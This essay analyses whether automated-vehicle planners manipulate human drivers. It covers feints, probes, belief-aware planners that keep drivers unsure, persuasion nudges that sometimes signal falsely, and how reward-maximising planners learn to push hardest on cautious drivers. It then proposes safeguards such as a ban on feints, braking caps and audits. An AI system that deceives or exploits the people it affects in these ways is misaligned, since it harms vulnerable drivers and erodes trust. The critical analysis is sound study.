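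Nobody can drive without influencing other drivers, so influence can't be wrong in itself. A car that slows makes the car behind slow, and a vehicle that always waits teaches people to push in. Sagheb and colleagues use "influence" only for actions that change a person's behaviour in a way that helps the robot. Even by that narrower definition, a driver who indicates and is let into a lane has influenced someone.

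Influencing drivers is unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse every way of doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a packed subway train, where passengers can't help bumping into each other. A passenger who takes advantage of the crowding to shove a job rival out through the closing doors still wrongs him.

### Accounts of manipulation

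Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. On one account, it bypasses a person's reasoning, usually because she doesn't notice the influence. This fits subliminal advertising but doesn't cover nagging, which is easy to notice. On another, manipulation is trickery, which leads someone into a false belief, an unwarranted fear or some other faulty state of mind. Nagging need not involve trickery either, so a third account treats manipulation as pressure that makes refusing worse for the person without amounting to coercion. Some philosophers count either trickery or pressure as manipulation, but they then have to explain why such different things both qualify.

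Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation by software in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises its reward. It has intent if it can be understood as planning to use that influence. Intent in this sense doesn't imply that the system has a mind, and the designers remain responsible. The influence is covert to the extent that the person is unaware of it, and it harms her if she would have been better off without it. They think manipulation probably has to be covert. If she knows about the influence and accepts it, they call it persuasion, and if she knows but doesn't accept it, they call it coercion.

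Carroll and colleagues were writing mainly about recommender systems and chatbots, but their account fits planners well. In the push example, the vehicle has an incentive to make the human driver slow down, because that raises its reward. An influence-aware planner also has intent in their sense, because it plans through the driver's reaction. A predict-then-plan vehicle has the incentive without the intent. Carroll and colleagues suggest hiding such incentives from a system by giving it a deliberately wrong model, in which its actions don't affect the person. Predict-then-plan has always made that assumption, though engineers adopted it for simplicity.

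### Four movements towards the line

Suppose an automated vehicle on a ramp makes one of four movements near a driver in the adjacent lane. In a signalled merge, it indicates, matches her speed and enters if she opens a gap. In an unsignalled push, it moves over without indicating and relies on her to brake. In a probe, it moves slightly towards her to find out whether she is paying attention. In a feigned push, it moves as if to enter her lane, without planning to, in order to make her slow down.

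| Movement | Bypasses her reasoning? | Tricks her? | Pressures her? | On the account of Carroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signalled merge | No | No | Hardly | Persuasion, if she is willing |
| Unsignalled push | Partly, if she brakes by reflex | No, if the vehicle means to enter | Yes | Coercion, if she notices and objects |
| Probe | Yes, if she can't tell its purpose | Yes, if the vehicle has no plan to merge | A little | Manipulation, usually with little harm |
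| Feigned push | Yes, because its purpose is hidden | Yes | Yes | Manipulation |

The accounts differ most on the unsignalled push. The driver can see the vehicle coming, so very little is hidden, and on a covertness account the push isn't manipulation. But it may be worse than manipulation. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable choice, and in the merge game, once the vehicle has gone, the driver can choose only between 1 point and −20. If the vehicle can still move back and the driver has plenty of room, she has a real choice, and the push is closer to a request.

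One test for the other movements is whether the vehicle would merge if the driver made room. If it would stay on the ramp, the movement was a feint. By this test, the 2016 attention probes look like feints, because the vehicle moved back afterwards. A probe that leads to a merge when the driver yields passes, because it correctly indicated what the vehicle would do.

Harm is not a very good way to tell the four movements apart. Even a polite merge leaves the driver slightly worse off than if the vehicle were absent, and the choice of baseline is as open here as it is for a courtesy term.

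Small changes in speed might bypass a driver's reasoning more literally than any of these movements. *In the driver's mind* cites an experiment in which people turned left in front of an oncoming vehicle more often if that vehicle slowed slightly. Its own experiment found no such effect on overtaking, even when the oncoming vehicle braked at 5 m/s² for two seconds, possibly because drivers were too far away to see the change. Covert influence of this kind therefore seems possible in some encounters but is not yet dependable.

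### How a planner comes to exploit caution

A planner can take advantage of timid drivers although nobody has asked it to. In the push example, let the human driver weigh tightness $c$ times as heavily as before:

$$R_H = -h^2 - c(h+u)^2$$

Her best response is now $h = -cu/(1+c)$, so a more cautious driver offsets more of any push. The remaining tightness is $u/(1+c)$. A leading vehicle therefore maximises

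$$-(u-2)^2 - \frac{u^2}{(1+c)^2}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad u = \frac{2(1+c)^2}{(1+c)^2+1}.$$

| Her weight on tightness, $c$ | Push $u$ | Her change of speed $h$ | Vehicle's reward | Her loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.38 | −0.46 | −1.23 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1.60 | −0.80 | −0.80 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 1.88 | −1.41 | −0.24 | 2.66 |

The more cautious she is, the harder the vehicle pushes and the more she loses. Some of the extra loss comes only from her stronger dislike of tight situations. If the vehicle still pushed by 1.6 when $c$ is 3, she would lose 1.92. The other 0.74 of her loss comes from the vehicle pushing harder because she yields more.

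The vehicle's reward function is the same in every row and has no term for caution. The effect isn't limited to planners that lead, since a Nash planner's push also rises, from 1.33 to 1.60, as $c$ goes from 1 to 3. Only the planner that ignores the driver's reaction pushes every driver by the same amount, 1.

The merge game gives a starker example, because the planner goes only when the probability that the other driver will yield is above 0.913. If one group of drivers yields 95% of the time and another 85%, a planner that can tell them apart goes in front of everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, so a modest difference in temperament determines who has to make room every time.

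Whether this counts as manipulation depends on how much intent the word requires. The planner aims to make her slow down, but it does not aim to single out timid drivers. Michael Klenk's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires less intent. On his account, a manipulator influences people without caring whether the method shows them a good reason to act. A reward function that counts only how much she slows fits that description, because it scores a considered decision to yield the same as braking in fear.

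### Planners that aim at beliefs

Some newer planners try to change what drivers believe about the vehicle. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, describe one for a vehicle that meets the same driver repeatedly. It estimates her belief $\phi$, which runs from 0 if she thinks the vehicle assertive to 1 if she expects it to yield. In its influence mode, it minimises

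$$w_e\,(1-H)^2 + w_d\,\phi^2,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of that belief. The first term, which has the larger weight, rewards keeping her unsure, and the second rewards making her think the vehicle assertive. In its trust mode, the planner does the reverse and becomes predictable and accommodating. An adaptive version switches to influence after too many failed merges, or when she seems to expect it to yield.

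The planner rejects motions that carry too much risk of a collision or a failed merge, but its formula does not rule out feints. Although keeping a driver unsure is different from giving her a false belief, it is still covert. Peng and colleagues note that critics could call this kind of unpredictability strategic dishonesty.

In simulation, the human driver got as far along the road with an assertive but predictable variant as with the yielding version, and Mun and colleagues conclude that influence depends on unpredictability. If so, an assertive vehicle may have little influence on drivers when it is honest about what it will do. But they had programmed the simulated driver to become cautious when unsure and aggressive when sure, so the result follows largely from that assumption.

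Peng and colleagues want influence without deception, and borrow an idea from economics called Bayesian persuasion. The vehicle commits publicly, in advance, to a rule for when it will nudge forward at a junction. It always nudges if it means to go, and sometimes nudges if it means to stop. The probability of the second kind of nudge, $b$, is as high as it can be while a nudge still persuades the driver to wait:

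$$b = \frac{\lambda\,\big(\theta - p^* + (1-\theta)\lambda\big)}{(1-\lambda)\,\big(p^* - (1-\theta)\lambda\big)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is how often the vehicle plans to go, $\theta$ is how much the driver trusts its signals, and $p^*$ is the minimum probability she must assign to the vehicle going before she will wait. With the paper's values of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, $b$ is about 0.22. The vehicle therefore nudges in 37.5% of encounters, and in nearly half of those it plans to stop.

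Peng and colleagues consider this transparent because the driver knows the rule. They also choose the length of the nudge so that a driver who relies on intuition should reach the same belief as one who has read the rule. If their model of intuition is right, the intuitive driver isn't misled about the odds. But real drivers won't have read the rule, and nobody has measured whether their intuitions match it. Each nudge by a vehicle that plans to stop also fails the test for a feint.

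The scheme's benefit is doubtful even under the paper's own payoffs. If the vehicle nudged only when it meant to go, drivers would wait in 20% of encounters. The scheme raises this by 17.5 percentage points, but in all of those additional encounters the driver waits for a vehicle that is stopping anyway. Honest nudging would be worth 0.8 points per encounter to the driver, compared with 0.45 under the scheme.

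The test involved eight automated and eight simulated human-driven cars on a figure-of-eight track, with no human participants. No cars collided under the scheme. But when the planner overestimated the drivers' trust, its nudges were too short to persuade them. It went anyway, and 20.3% of encounters ended in a collision.

In *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, Liu, Sun and Tian (2025) consider whether an external display may lie for a driver's own good. For example, a vehicle could display that it will go first and then yield, so that a driver turning across its path slows down. They oppose selfish deception. In their game model, a successful lie improved safety in 40 of 484 cases, and they report that a virtual-reality driving experiment supported the model's conclusions. A gain in 8% of cases is a weak reason to make every display less believable, especially as the displays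 made encounters less efficient when participants trusted them little.

### In defence of pushing in

Human drivers do most of these things too. They edge over, bluff a little and pick the gap in front of the driver who looks likely to give way, and few people call this manipulation. Even philosophers who presume that manipulation is wrong often make an exception where everyone expects it, as with a feint in sport. A defender of these vehicles can argue that merging in heavy traffic has similar customs, and that a driver who joins a busy road knows people will edge in front of her.

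Influencing a driver usually delays her by only a couple of seconds. Suppose an automated vehicle merges by getting her to slow down, which delays her and nine cars behind her by two seconds each. Waiting for a gap instead would hold the vehicle and nine cars behind it on the ramp for thirty seconds each. Merging causes 20 seconds of delay in total, and waiting causes 300. Refusing to influence anyone would spare the ten drivers on the main lane a short delay but impose a longer one on the people in the ten vehicles on the ramp, who haven't agreed to be delayed either.

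Predictable, assertive driving may also be more honest than timid driving. If a vehicle moves over only when it means to merge, and does merge when the other driver makes room, its movement gives her accurate information. If it creeps and hesitates, she can't easily tell what it will do. Carroll and colleagues argue more generally that almost any software system that deals with people will influence them, and that some systems would be useless if they didn't.

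This argument is a good defence of a visible push that leaves the other driver room to refuse, but it does little to justify feints. The comparison with human drivers is also weaker than it seems.

### What changes when a fleet does it

A person who forces her way into a gap risks injury or death, while an empty robotaxi risks only damage to itself. If the robotaxi's crash payoff in the merge game were −2 instead of −20, it would go whenever the chance that the human driver would yield exceeded 0.6 instead of 0.913, although a crash would be just as bad for her. Designers can correct this by counting her injuries in full in the vehicle's crash payoff, but its restraint then depends on a number that somebody chose.

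In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) found that a planner balancing everyone's risks reduced total risk the most, while accepting slightly more risk for its own vehicle, which they say is how people drive. An earlier planner was meant to distribute risk fairly based on four ethical principles, but critics replied that the principles can conflict.

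Scale also matters, because a fleet running one policy treats a timid driver the same way every time. Among human drivers, some push in front of her and others let her go, so her bad luck partly evens out. If older or newly licensed drivers brake more readily than others, the fleet will keep merging in front of them, without recording anyone's age. Each encounter may delay them by only two seconds, but the same people are delayed repeatedly, and some may give up driving on busy roads.

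Defenders of influencing drivers can answer that a fleet that is never assertive also leaves some people worse off. Alhuraish and colleagues found that drivers cut in closer ahead of Waymo's vehicles, and the passengers bear any delay. That is a reason to allow some assertiveness, but not to direct it at the drivers who resist least.

### How people take it

Mun and colleagues asked 30 people to drive a simulator through 20 merges with each version of their planner. These are the median ratings on a seven-point scale:

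| | Trust mode | Influence mode | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Tension or unease | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Trust that it would behave safely | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The adaptive version got drivers to make room about as effectively as the influence mode, and drivers trusted it significantly more. They still found it clearly less comfortable than the version that yielded. Only the drivers who had to make room gave ratings, and passengers on the ramp might have given the opposite ones. The participants were 28 years old on average, so the study provides little evidence about older drivers.

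In the merging experiment in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, one participant called the human-driven cars normal and the automated ones "aggressive, reckless". Others complained that they couldn't tell what the automated vehicles were going to do. The New York drivers preferred the responsive vehicle to the one that never yielded.

People also dislike vehicles that get in the way. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) collected views mostly from people who had encountered the vehicles from the outside. Some complained that the vehicles came too close or forced others to swerve. Some complained that they blocked traffic, including emergency vehicles. An expert interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) thought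 that public acceptance would depend on natural merging and smooth lane changes as well as safety. The evidence, which comes from small or self-selected groups, suggests that people will tolerate a vehicle that takes its turn firmly.

### Matching safeguards to objections

A ban on feints, movements that signal a maneuver the vehicle doesn't plan to make, would answer the objection that these vehicles trick drivers. An inspector could enforce it by rerunning the planner from a recorded moment with a simulated driver who makes room. If the vehicle still doesn't merge, its movement was a feint. The ban would cover the misleading nudges in Bayesian persuasion and any probe that the vehicle doesn't plan to follow up. It wouldn't cover rewarding the planner for keeping drivers unsure, which needs a separate ban.

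Answering the objection to coercion requires a cap on how hard the vehicle may make someone brake. In the push example, a cap also protects cautious drivers. They slow more for the same push, so the vehicle must push them less. If the vehicle may not slow anyone by more than 0.5, it can push an ordinary driver by 1 but a cautious driver with $c = 3$ by only 0.67.

A courtesy weight, which sets how much the other driver's loss counts in the vehicle's planning, protects cautious drivers only if it is high enough. At a weight of 0.5, the vehicle pushes the cautious driver harder than the ordinary one (1.39 against 1.33). At 0.75 it pushes them equally, and at 1 it pushes the cautious driver slightly less (1.10 against 1.14). The planner may also misclassify a frightened driver as a willing one.

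None of these rules would reveal whether a fleet keeps imposing on the same kind of driver, so somebody has to audit who yields. The vehicles' own sensors record how much room each driver kept before a merge and how hard the driver braked during it. An auditor could check whether the drivers who kept the most room do more than their share of the braking, without identifying them. Getting the data may be harder than analyzing it. Carroll and colleagues point out that outside researchers need a company's permission to study its systems, and that companies rarely give it when the findings might embarrass them.
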